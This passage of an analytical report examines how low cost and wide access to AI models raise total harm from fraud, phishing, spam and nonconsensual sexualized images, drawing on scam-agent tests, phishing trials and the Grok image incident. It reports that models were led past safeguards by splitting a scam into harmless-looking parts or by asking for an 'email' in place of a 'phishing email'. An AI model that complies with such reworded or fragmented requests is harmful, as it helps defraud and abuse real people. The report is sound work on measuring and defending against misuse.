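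Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to undiscovered software flaws, which defenders can find and fix. It applies less clearly to fraud, since defenders can't change a lonely person's willingness to trust a stranger. Defenders also have to keep up with attackers' investment. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. If they are right, most of the added harm from a release could come in the early months, before banks and software makers catch up.

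Some of the crime people commit with a model replaces other crime. The formula subtracts what the same fraudster would have stolen without the model, but not what a different fraudster would have stolen from the same victim. Herley and Florêncio expect this kind of displacement when phishing gets easier, with phishers in places where other work pays badly driving out those who have better options. If a third of the 9,000 extra victims would have lost the same money to somebody else, the model adds $12 million in losses, not $18 million. A count of AI-assisted frauds would still include all 9,000 victims, so researchers have to look at total fraud to measure the net effect.

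Overloaded institutions can make the total larger than the formula implies. Suppose a police fraud unit can investigate 500 reports a month and receives 480. Ten more reports a month make little difference, but forty more create a backlog that grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. Everyone then waits longer, including people whose cases have nothing to do with AI. If fraudsters notice that reports are going uninvestigated, they will make more attempts, and others may join them.

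Kasirzadeh describes a general pattern in which one failure overloads other parts of a system, as when the loss of one power station causes failures across an electrical grid. A small extra load can do great damage to a system close to its limit but hardly any to one with spare capacity. Anyone estimating summed harm therefore needs some idea of how busy the police, courts and banks already are.

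### Systemic, structural and accumulative risk

Systemic risk is one of several established terms that sound much like summed harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They list scams and fraud under malicious use, and effects on the labour market and on human autonomy under systemic risks. An office worker can lose her job to AI without anybody misusing a model, whereas in the fraud example every dollar lost goes to somebody who set out to steal it, however many thieves there are.

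The idea of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argues that sorting dangers into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. A technology can also create danger by changing the situation in which people make decisions. The paper's example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians believe this helped cause the war, even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them.

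Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that in such situations, changing one person's behavior would leave the level of risk almost unchanged. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Stopping one person barely reduces summed harm either, since stopping one of the 10,000 fraudsters saves only $1,800. But stopping all of them would end the harm, whereas the railway timetables would have put pressure on any government, however well-meaning. A cheap tool that tempts thousands of people into fraud has changed their incentives, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach involves looking at the tool's price and availability as well as the people who use it.

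Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe from AI could come gradually as well as suddenly. In what she calls accumulative existential risk, smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems until some further shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, where manipulation, hacking, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse. Most writing on existential risk from AI imagines a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, explicitly excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

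Fraud and hacking could contribute to such a decline, so the same crimes might be counted in both calculations. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires the disruptions to interact, push society past a threshold and end in collapse. Summed harm doesn't depend on any of this, since the 9,000 extra victims have lost $18 million even if every bank, court and police force copes well.

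## How low cost and wide access multiply harm

The formula for summed harm takes the number of misusers and the number of attempts each makes as given, but both depend partly on the tool. People make more attempts when each one takes little money or effort, and more people misuse a tool when it is already on their phones.

### When an attempt pays

A fraudulent attempt pays, on average, when its chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds its cost:

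s × G > C

The fraudsters in the earlier example succeed once in 1,000 attempts and take $2,000 with each success, so an attempt brings in $2 on average. If an attempt costs $10 of somebody's time, they lose $8 per attempt and will soon give up. If it costs $1, they gain $1 per attempt and have a reason to make as many as they can.

As costs fall, harm can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. A fall from $10 to $3 changes nothing in this example, because each attempt still loses money, but a further fall to $1 makes the fraud profitable. A developer that saw no increase in fraud after the first price cut could wrongly conclude that price doesn't matter.

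How much the cost matters depends on the size of the gain. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) reproduces US Federal Trade Commission figures that show a median loss to romance scams of about $2,050 in the first three quarters of 2025. But 33,914 people reported losing $1.162 billion altogether, an average of about $34,000. The average matters more to a scammer than the median because it determines income over many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each is worth $34 on average, so romance fraud can be profitable even when a person types every message. It doesn't depend on a cheap model, though one would make it more profitable and probably more common.

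At the same success rate, a fraud that takes $70 from each victim earns only 7 cents per attempt on average, and nobody can hire a person to hold a conversation for 7 cents. The cost of conversation can therefore determine whether anybody commits small frauds like this at all.

### Why scammers put most people off

Many frauds begin with a step that costs almost nothing, such as emailing a million people. The next step takes much more labor, because somebody has to answer the people who reply, sometimes for weeks, and most of them will back out before they pay.

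Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria. On a website that catalogs scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned the country, although the Nigerian fortune was by then such a well-known lie that Google offered "Nigerian Scam" as a suggested search. Scammers were already inventing the rest of the story, so they could surely have named a different country.

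Herley calls a person "viable" if an attack on him would yield a profit, and uses *d* for the share of viable people in a population. Attacking everybody pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

where *C* is again the cost of an attack but *G* is now the profit from a viable victim after that cost. Since G + C is what the victim hands over, this is the same break-even condition as before. If 1% of people are viable, the profit from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

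When attacking everybody doesn't pay, the scammer has to choose, and he can't see who is gullible. He can, however, write an email so absurd that sceptical people ignore it. Suppose a plausible email draws 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will eventually pay $2,000, while an absurd one draws 100 replies, five of them from people who will pay. The figures are invented, but they show why the scammer's choice depends on what each conversation costs him:

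| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $30 a conversation | Profit at 30 cents a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $19,700 |
| Absurd | 100 | 5 | $7,000 | $9,970 |

When each conversation costs the scammer $30, he sends the absurd email and finds five victims. The plausible email would find ten, but he would spend more talking to the 990 people who never pay than he would take from the ten who do. At 30 cents a conversation, he can afford to talk to everyone, so he sends the plausible email and finds ten victims, including people who used to be safe because they were too much work for him.

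Herley's explanation of the emails is open to doubt. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send the Nigerian ones, mostly without success, and a few better-written emails make most of the money. That would undermine his explanation, but his arithmetic about replies would still hold for anyone who has to spend time or money handling them.

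He also works out how selective a scammer should be if the scammer can partly tell viable people from non-viable ones. In his main example, a scammer shown one of each picks the viable person 90% of the time. We can use his figures to calculate the effect of cheaper conversations. Suppose one person in 100 is viable and would hand over $1,000. If a conversation costs $100, the scammer profits most by approaching 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of everyone else. If it costs $10, the scammer profits most by approaching about 82% of the viable people and 18% of everyone else.

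In a population of a million, the tenfold fall in cost raises the number of victims from 3,400 to about 8,200. The number of people the scammer pursues without getting any money rises much more, from about 13,000 to 180,000. These people still lose time, and in a romance scam they may also be hurt emotionally. Herley says it is reasonable to argue that mass attacks like spam do far more harm to the people who never pay than the attackers gain from those who do.

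The cost of each conversation also protects people who differ. If the same victims belong to 20 groups, each of which falls for a different attack, Herley finds that the scammer's best plan catches 17 times fewer of them. A small language community or people with an unusual hobby may be too few to justify a tailored attack. But his result depends on the ratio of cost to gain, so a twentyfold fall in cost would remove almost all of this protection.

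Finally, cost keeps out criminals who have little money to lose. Herley considers an attacker who finds one victim in every 1,000 attempts and pays $20 for each attempt. If he starts with $10,000, he can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of going broke before he finds a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, 500 attempts would cost $100. He would be just as likely to fail, but far more people can afford to lose $100 and try again the next month. So cheaper attempts should increase both the number of misusers and the number of attempts each one makes.

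### When a model answers the replies

Researchers can test whether a model can take over the expensive part of a scam. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) built a synthetic online environment to find out whether AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps by themselves) could run a romance scam more cheaply than workers in a scam center.

The environment linked a dating service, a social network and webmail. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), each of 19 models made ten attempts. An attempt counted as complete if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Human reviewers checked the system's judgments of whether attempts were complete.

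The agents completed 21 of the 190 attempts (11%), all with open-weight models. The frontier models' safety features worked, and the closed models generally stopped earlier in the process. Very small models weren't capable enough to run the scam on their own. The dangerous models were the moderately sized open-weight ones, which were capable enough and didn't refuse. Francis and colleagues estimate that these models would cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labor.

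The weakest and the most capable models were therefore the least suited to this crime. A developer that tests only its most capable model, assuming its weaker ones must be safer, would miss this pattern.

A completed attempt with an open-weight model cost about $0.20 on average, and the average cost per run was about $0.30. If the $0.30 average covers all 190 runs, they cost about $57 in total, or $2.70 for each request for money. But a scammer would find a model that works and use only that one, rather than keep paying for models that fail.

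In the break-even example, cutting the cost of an attempt by 90%, from $10 to $1, turns a loss into a profit. A scammer who takes $2,000 from each victim breaks even with one success in 200 attempts at $10 each, or one in 10,000 at $0.20 each.

These figures probably make the agents look more effective and cheaper than they would be in a real fraud. The researchers programmed the synthetic targets to comply so that they could watch each agent complete the whole sequence, so the 11% is not an estimate of how many people would pay. Real targets get suspicious, want to talk on the phone, or stop answering. The experiment also left out account bans and the long courtships of real romance scams. Longer courtships would use many more tokens, although they also cost more with human workers. The $0.20 covers only the model, not the accounts, stolen photographs and other expenses of a working fraud.

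In another respect, the test was too easy on the models' safeguards. The researchers used one common setup and did not try to trick the models into cooperating or adjust the instructions to suit each model, both of which a criminal would try.

How a scammer describes the task to a model may matter a great deal. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, where the seller offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire instructed the models to get the buyer to send the money, but never used the word "scam". Eight of the ten models complied in almost every conversation, including closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The buyer ended up paying in 737 of 1,200 conversations.

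The results seem to conflict with the closed models' good behavior in the romance test, possibly because a model running a whole romance scam encounters a false identity, a courtship and a demand for money, while Squire's sellers encountered only a man with some patio furniture. If so, a scammer could get help from a well-protected model by giving it only the harmless-looking parts of the job.

The same language model played both Squire's buyers and the seller, and she doesn't present the payment rate as a forecast of what people would do. The costs are more informative. Running all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each, so one $70 fee pays for about 4,600 conversations. The fraud worth 7 cents an attempt, too little to cover human labor, is now profitable.

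There is less evidence from real people, but it doesn't suggest that bots, though cheaper, are worse at scamming than humans. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a romance-scam study in which bots got people to install a suspicious app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for humans. If payments rose in the same proportion, an attempt worth $2 would be worth about $5. But installing an app is a much smaller step than sending money, so payments could rise much less.

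### Running the scam on one's own hardware

The failure of very small models is reassuring only if it lasts. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) uses benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models on a Hugging Face leaderboard to study how quickly smaller models gain the abilities of larger ones.

Puri, a researcher at RAND, tracked the size of the models that beat a given average score on six tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had beaten that score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52% at the time. The trend was similar for each of the six tests.

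He then estimated how much computing power a criminal would need for several kinds of campaign, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion. He modeled the campaigns on real cases, such as a network of automated accounts that posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages about the Brexit referendum and a business email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars.

Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computing power needed to generate each piece, and ran simulations with varied assumptions about factors such as message length and image sharpness. Most of the estimates were within the capacity of a single chip, either the M2 Ultra in an Apple desktop computer or the V100, an older data-center chip from Nvidia. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimates for every campaign. Puri puts their price on eBay at "mere thousands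 of dollars".

A scammer who runs a model on their own computer pays little more than the cost of electricity for each additional message. They have no account that the developer could close, and the hardware is too common to ration. A cap on computing power high enough to allow a single biomedical experiment could also allow someone to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

But Puri measured what it takes to produce the material, not whether it would fool anyone. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for all of these campaigns, which he concedes is "not totally proven". He also accepts that developers may have tuned models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful. A small model that matches an older large one on exam questions may still lose track of a two-week conversation.

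The romance-scam test supports Puri's caution, since very small models failed it ten months after his paper appeared. However, his leaderboard data are old. The latest Llama model he plotted is Meta's Llama 3.3, and small models have improved a great deal since. If the size needed for a given ability keeps falling at anything like the rate he reported, the lower limit that Francis and colleagues found will not protect anybody for long.

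### A tool people already have

Cost is only part of what stops people from misusing a tool. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague, and can get one only from criminal sites, has to learn that such sites exist, find one that works, trust it with his payment details and risk infecting his computer. He also has to see himself as somebody who uses such sites. None of these steps is difficult, but at each one he may lose interest or change his mind. If four such steps each deter half of the people who reach them, only one person in 16 completes all four.

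A tool inside a popular app removes all of these steps. The man is already logged in, the colleague's photograph is on his screen, and he may have just watched other people do the same thing without getting into trouble. In this example, 16 times as many people would finish, even if the images were no better than those available elsewhere.

Something close to this happened on the social network X in the winter of 2025–26. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account there, and users can ask it to alter images. According to The Independent, a feature for altering real photographs appeared on December 29. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women in photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

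Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted Grok's images for The New York Times, using data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

Not all of these images were sexual, and there are two estimates of how many were. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimate that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

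The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces figures showing that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million overall. The center's estimate is higher partly because it included images of men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

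The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the center estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, but even the low end of that range is large.

Both estimates count images, not offenders or victims. A million images could come from a million people who each made one or from 10,000 people who each made a hundred, and some of the people depicted may have consented to the images. The data can't separate the misuse rate from the number of attempts per misuser. A company deciding whether to ban accounts or change the tool would want to know which of the two had grown.

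Better technology can't explain much of the increase. Puri notes that DeepNude, a 2019 app that undressed women in photographs, used a lightweight model that ran on ordinary hardware, and that copies are still around. Grok would probably have shown little uplift over those tools. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had.

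For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. People had to seek it out, whereas Grok's images appeared in front of people who were reading the news. A pornographic video may well hurt its victim more than a picture of her in a bikini, so the numbers don't measure total harm, but they do show how much further a tool can spread when it comes with the app.

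But we shouldn't attribute the whole fourteenfold rise to access. Users could already ask Grok for images before December 29, and the new feature, Musk's picture and the general excitement all arrived within days of each other. Access to a tool may matter much less until someone famous shows what it can do.

### What happened when X added obstacles

On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation to users who pay for certain premium features, and Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

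The paywall is the more instructive of the two changes because it didn't make Grok less capable, and a determined offender could have paid. If a subscription was enough to stop many people, they were probably weakly motivated, and a test built around a determined attacker leaves such people out. Some of the drop may have had other causes, since the novelty was wearing off and governments had started to investigate.

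The drop in public images also overstates the drop in total misuse, because the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app still undressed real people after X had restricted its own feature. The size of the overstatement is unknown because nobody outside the company could count the private images.

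Governments reacted quickly by their own standards. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations within weeks, and several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. In September 2026, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, nine months after the nine-day flood of images, Ofcom was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation. An investigation can punish a company and deter others, but when harm builds up this fast, most victims' pictures are already online by the time it starts.

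### When cost and access change together

Lower cost mostly increases the number of attempts per misuser, and wider access mostly increases the number of misusers. Total harm depends on the product of these two numbers.

Suppose that 1,000 criminals use an expensive tool that few other people know about, and each makes 100 attempts a year. Making the tool cheap raises that to 1,000 attempts, and putting it in a popular app raises the number of misusers to 20,000. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the number of victims per year is:

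| | Expensive tool | Cheap tool |
|---|---|---|
| Few people know of it | 100 | 1,000 |
| In a popular app | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Lower cost alone adds 900 victims a year, and wider access alone adds 1,900. Adding both increases to the starting number would give 2,900 victims a year, but the table shows 20,000 when the two changes happen together.

Low cost and wide access tend to come together, because a company can afford to give a tool away to a hundred million people only if each use costs it very little. Estimating the effect of either one separately would therefore be most misleading for models cheap enough to put in every phone.

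Multiplying averages can also overstate the harm, because newcomers may be less persistent than the criminals who were serious enough about fraud to seek out the expensive tool. If the 19,000 newcomers lose interest after 50 attempts each, while the original 1,000 make 1,000 each, the total is 1,950 victims, less than a tenth of the figure in the table.

For fraud, I would expect — to judge from the effort involved — 

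newcomers to drop out quickly, because even an automated scam takes some organizing. A fake nude takes a minute, and a single one can do serious harm. The simple multiplication is therefore closer to the truth for abusive images than for fraud.

### What a cheap model does not supply

A fraudster has to reach people, persuade them, collect and keep their money, and stay out of prison. If a model makes one of these tasks nearly free, the others still limit how much he can steal.

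Collecting the money is often the hardest part. Herley points out that criminals may steal millions of passwords, but to empty the bank accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on. Suppose that a gang persuades 40 people a month to pay and has enough mule accounts to handle 60 payments. If a model helps the gang persuade 400 people a month, it can still collect only 60 payments, so a tenfold increase in willing victims raises its takings by only half.

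*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of fraud around this shortage. In the model, defenders run AI agents that pose as victims and play along until the scammer reveals where to send the money. The defenders then report the account, and the scammer has to replace it. Scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up more than a certain share of a scammer's contacts. These results come from simulations with assumed costs, so they show how such a defense could work but don't measure its effectiveness in practice.

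Herley had already suggested planting false targets to waste scammers' effort. This is much less effective when a wasted conversation costs the scammer 20 cents instead of $10. Losing a bank account still costs scammers as much as before, so bank accounts are a better target for defenders.

The supply of mules can grow, however. Satyam and colleagues note that criminals recruit unwitting mules through fake job offers and romance scams, which also rely on conversation. A model that persuades people to send money could probably persuade other people to receive it, in which case cheap AI would ease the shortage of mules that limits fraud.

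Fraudsters also have to find victims. Squire's test began after a buyer had written to the seller, and she notes that a real scam needs a marketplace listing and an account that moderators don't delete. Platforms can make new accounts scarce by checking phone numbers or limiting how many strangers a new user may contact.

Some operators get around the platforms by building their own. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. Three in four of the profiles were AI. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. Automation reduced the studio's need for staff, but it still hired real people, mainly for video calls, and its reliance on them limited how many customers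 it could serve.

Then there is the fear of arrest, which we can add to the break-even condition as a further cost:

s × G > C + q × F

Here *q* is the chance that an attempt leads to arrest and *F* is how much the fraudster would pay to avoid arrest. Suppose an attempt is worth $2 and costs 20 cents. If *q* is one in 10,000 and *F* is $50,000, the risk costs him $5 per attempt, so the fraud isn't worth it even if the model is free. If he lives somewhere the police are unlikely to pursue him and *q* is one in a million, the risk costs him 5 cents and he goes ahead.

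Herley assumes that internet criminals face a negligible risk of arrest, which may be about right for an organized gang abroad. An ordinary person who misuses an app under his own name, in a country with working police, has much more to lose, but that deters him only if he believes somebody might pursue him. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress women did so in public posts, so they can't have been very worried, and seeing thousands of others do the same would have reassured them.

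Users faced none of the other obstacles either. They did not have to collect money, and they did not have to search for victims because the photographs were already on the site. Grok also published the results for them. Once a tool for this kind of harm is free and available to everyone, the company's own safeguards are almost the only thing left to slow the growth in misuse.

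## What spam and fraud show

Sending spam email cost almost nothing long before language models existed, so researchers have had time to study who profits from it and what limits it. Their work and newer research on AI deal with three parts of the formula for summed harm that are easy to confuse: the volume of messages, their success rate and the victims' losses. If spammers double their output and filters catch all the extra messages, volume doubles but losses stay the same.

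### Spam before language models

By 2008, spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day, but few people outside the business knew how well it paid. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found out by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's controllers sent orders to these computers through intermediaries. The researchers ran eight of the intermediaries and changed the links in some of the emails, which Storm would have sent anyway, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the spammers' website.

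*Spamalytics* covers more than 469 million emails in three campaigns. The largest campaign sent about 348 million emails over 19 days to advertise an online pharmacy. The researchers' copy of the pharmacy website took no card details, so they counted a visitor who tried to buy something as a sale. Buytaert, in a blog post with the same title, reports one sale for every 12.5 million emails, or about 28 sales. Advertisers who sent letters by post could expect replies from 2.15% of recipients, a rate about 270,000 times higher.

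Even this tiny rate implied more than $3.5 million a year for a big spam network. That estimate is a long extrapolation, because the experiment covered only about 1.5% of Storm's output for less than four weeks. With so few sales, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about one in 9 million to one in 19 million. But $3.5 million a year is less than $10,000 a day, and an IBM employee had publicly said that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". People had apparently assumed that so much spam must bring in a huge income.

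Only spammers who could send email very cheaply could make even $3.5 million. Kanich and colleagues cite a retail price of just under $80 for sending a million emails. At that price, the 12.5 million emails behind each sale would cost about $1,000, which is more than most people would spend on an order of pills, and a spammer working on commission kept only 40% to 50% of the sale price. If he earned $50 per sale, he would break even at $4 per million emails. A spammer who controlled the hijacked computers himself might send emails that cheaply, but one who paid the retail price would lose money.

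Filters reduced what spammers gained from each email they sent. In one of the other two campaigns, which tried to infect people's computers, the recipients' mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the emails. But spammers adapted to each new defense. When mail servers began to block messages from known spamming machines, spammers switched to hijacked computers that had no history of sending spam. When filters began to detect repeated text, spammers wrote programs that varied every message. They also sent more messages to make up for those the filters caught, so better filters can raise the volume of spam while reducing the harm it does.

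The Storm botnet varied its spam messages with templates and lists of interchangeable words. Restricting writing software would have done almost nothing to stop it, because its operators could already produce the text for free.

### Three banks

A spammer who sells something also has to get paid. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything a spammer needs to turn an email into money, including domain names, web hosting and payment services. The researchers bought advertised products and noted which banks took the payments. Three banks handled most of the sales, as Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* (2011) reported, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60% of the researchers' purchases.

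Most anti-spam work at the time went into filtering emails, blocking links and taking down websites. A spammer can register a new web address cheaply and quickly, but few banks would knowingly accept him as a customer. According to Discover's *How to stop spammers*, the researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts, much as rules already stopped some payments for online gambling.

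The same approach should work against AI-written spam that sells goods by card, since the seller still needs a bank to process the payments however well the advertisement is written. It will do less against fraudsters who persuade victims to send cryptocurrency, because those payments never pass through a card network. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists cryptocurrency complaints among the costliest the FBI received that year. Defenders would have to find exchanges that play the same role as the three banks, where criminals turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

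### How much spam models write

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to estimate how much malicious email language models write. Nobody can tell for certain whether a model wrote a particular email, so the researchers used emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to measure how often their detectors wrongly flagged human-written emails. People wrote practically all of those older emails, which means that any the detectors attributed to AI were almost certainly false alarms.

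They then ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of emails from February 2022 to April 2025. All three showed a steady rise in AI-written text after ChatGPT's release. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a boss or colleague to get an employee to transfer money. These figures come from the most precise detector and are meant to be conservative. The rise in AI-written spam was uneven, and DIGIT reports a jump in March 2024 and fluctuations from July.

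The gap between 51% and 14% makes sense. A spammer needs thousands of versions of a message, so automated writing saves him a lot of work. A criminal who wants one finance director to approve one transfer may spend days learning who her suppliers are and only minutes writing the email, so automating the writing would save him little time.

AI changed the wording of the emails more than the tricks in them. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, and some were reworded copies of one another, but they put no more pressure on the reader to act quickly. Asaf Cidon of Columbia, one of the researchers, told TechRepublic that AI-written spam isn't a worry as long as it remains text, according to *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. At least for getting past filters, spammers were using the models as they had used Storm's templates in 2008.

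A share of 51% also doesn't show that there is more spam. Suppose spammers used to send 100 messages a day. If they now write 51 of the 100 with AI, the share is 51% and the volume is unchanged. If they still write 100 by hand and add 104 written with AI, the share is again 51%, but the volume has doubled. Telling these cases apart requires a count of all spam over several years, adjusted for other reasons spammers might send more.

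The sample is also limited to emails that Barracuda detected. If good grammar helps an email get past filters, the sample misses the most successful AI-written emails, and the true share is higher.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. A count from a single quarter can't show whether AI has increased phishing.

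### Whether AI-written emails fool more people

Cidon told Columbia Magazine that phishing doesn't trick most people but stays profitable because it is so cheap. Criminals could therefore gain a lot from a modest increase in its success rate. The best test of whether AI raises that rate is a trial at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*.

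The researchers ran the trial with 7,741 employees as part of the university's regular phishing training. They found public information online about 4,010 of them. For each of these employees, a program searched the web for their email address and downloaded the first five results. Language models then extracted the relevant facts, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organizer, and composed an email.

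All of these models were small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The one that wrote the emails had 14 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as Ergo. The researchers had fine-tuned it on example emails from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. They avoided online services for this work because a criminal who wanted secrecy would do the same.

Of the people with public information, 3,310 got one of these personalized emails. Another 100, chosen at random, got emails that a phishing researcher wrote by hand, taking seven minutes for each and using the same amount of web material. The remaining 600, and everybody without public information, got a generic email, either a fake password reset written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

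| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People with public information* | | | |
| Personalized by small models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| *People without public information* | | | |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
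| Generic, written by a person | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for AI-personalized emails, as a share of emails sent rather than delivered. They also report that personalization multiplies clicks by 2.74, but the figure in BIFOLD's press release, *AI Goes Phishing*, is 2.4. The 2.74 figure matches a comparison of all personalized emails, including the handwritten ones, with all generic emails. But many of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked on generic emails less often than other recipients did.

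A fairer comparison includes only people with public information. Among them, 10.4% clicked on the AI-personalized emails and 5.9% on the generic ones, a ratio of about 1.8. Only 32 people in this group clicked on a generic email, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. That is still a real gain for models well below the frontier. The generic emails also had different subjects, so some of the gain may come from the subject rather than the personal details.

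More information about a person did not make the emails more convincing. The third of targets with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with over 12% for each of the other two thirds. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and drift off the subject. A stronger model might not do this. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test.

The results may understate the danger because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and it trains them regularly. On the other hand, the researchers had the university's spam filter let all the emails through. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. They point out that once anyone had noticed the campaign, a filter could have caught the emails by sender name, so a criminal who reused the same senders would probably do worse over time.

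### The cost of a click

The AI-personalized emails cost about 3 cents each, or about 29 cents per click. Emails written by hand drew clicks more than twice as often, but each click took about 29 minutes of work, which comes to nearly $10 at a wage of $20 an hour. A criminal with one very valuable target would still do better to write the email himself, but one with a list of 4,000 employees would clearly do better to use the models.

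Personalized emails are a less obvious choice for ordinary spam. At the 2008 retail price, 3 cents would have paid for at least 375 bulk emails, and personalization less than doubles the clicks. It is worth the money when there are few suitable recipients, as when someone is trying to break into one particular organization, or when each success is worth a lot. AI therefore seems more likely to spread targeted phishing to people who were previously not worth the effort than to replace spam.

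Two other trials suggest that better models can match people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54%. When people checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%. The automated emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024.

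With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates for the experts and the AI could each be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The AI also had an advantage because it had information about each target's projects and interests, while the experts' email was aimed at academics in general. In Braunschweig, the human writer also tailored each email to its recipient, and easily beat the small models.

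Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They also find that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same thing if asked for an "email". They conclude that stricter refusals would get in the way of legitimate uses, because a good phishing email may differ from an honest one only in the sender's intent.

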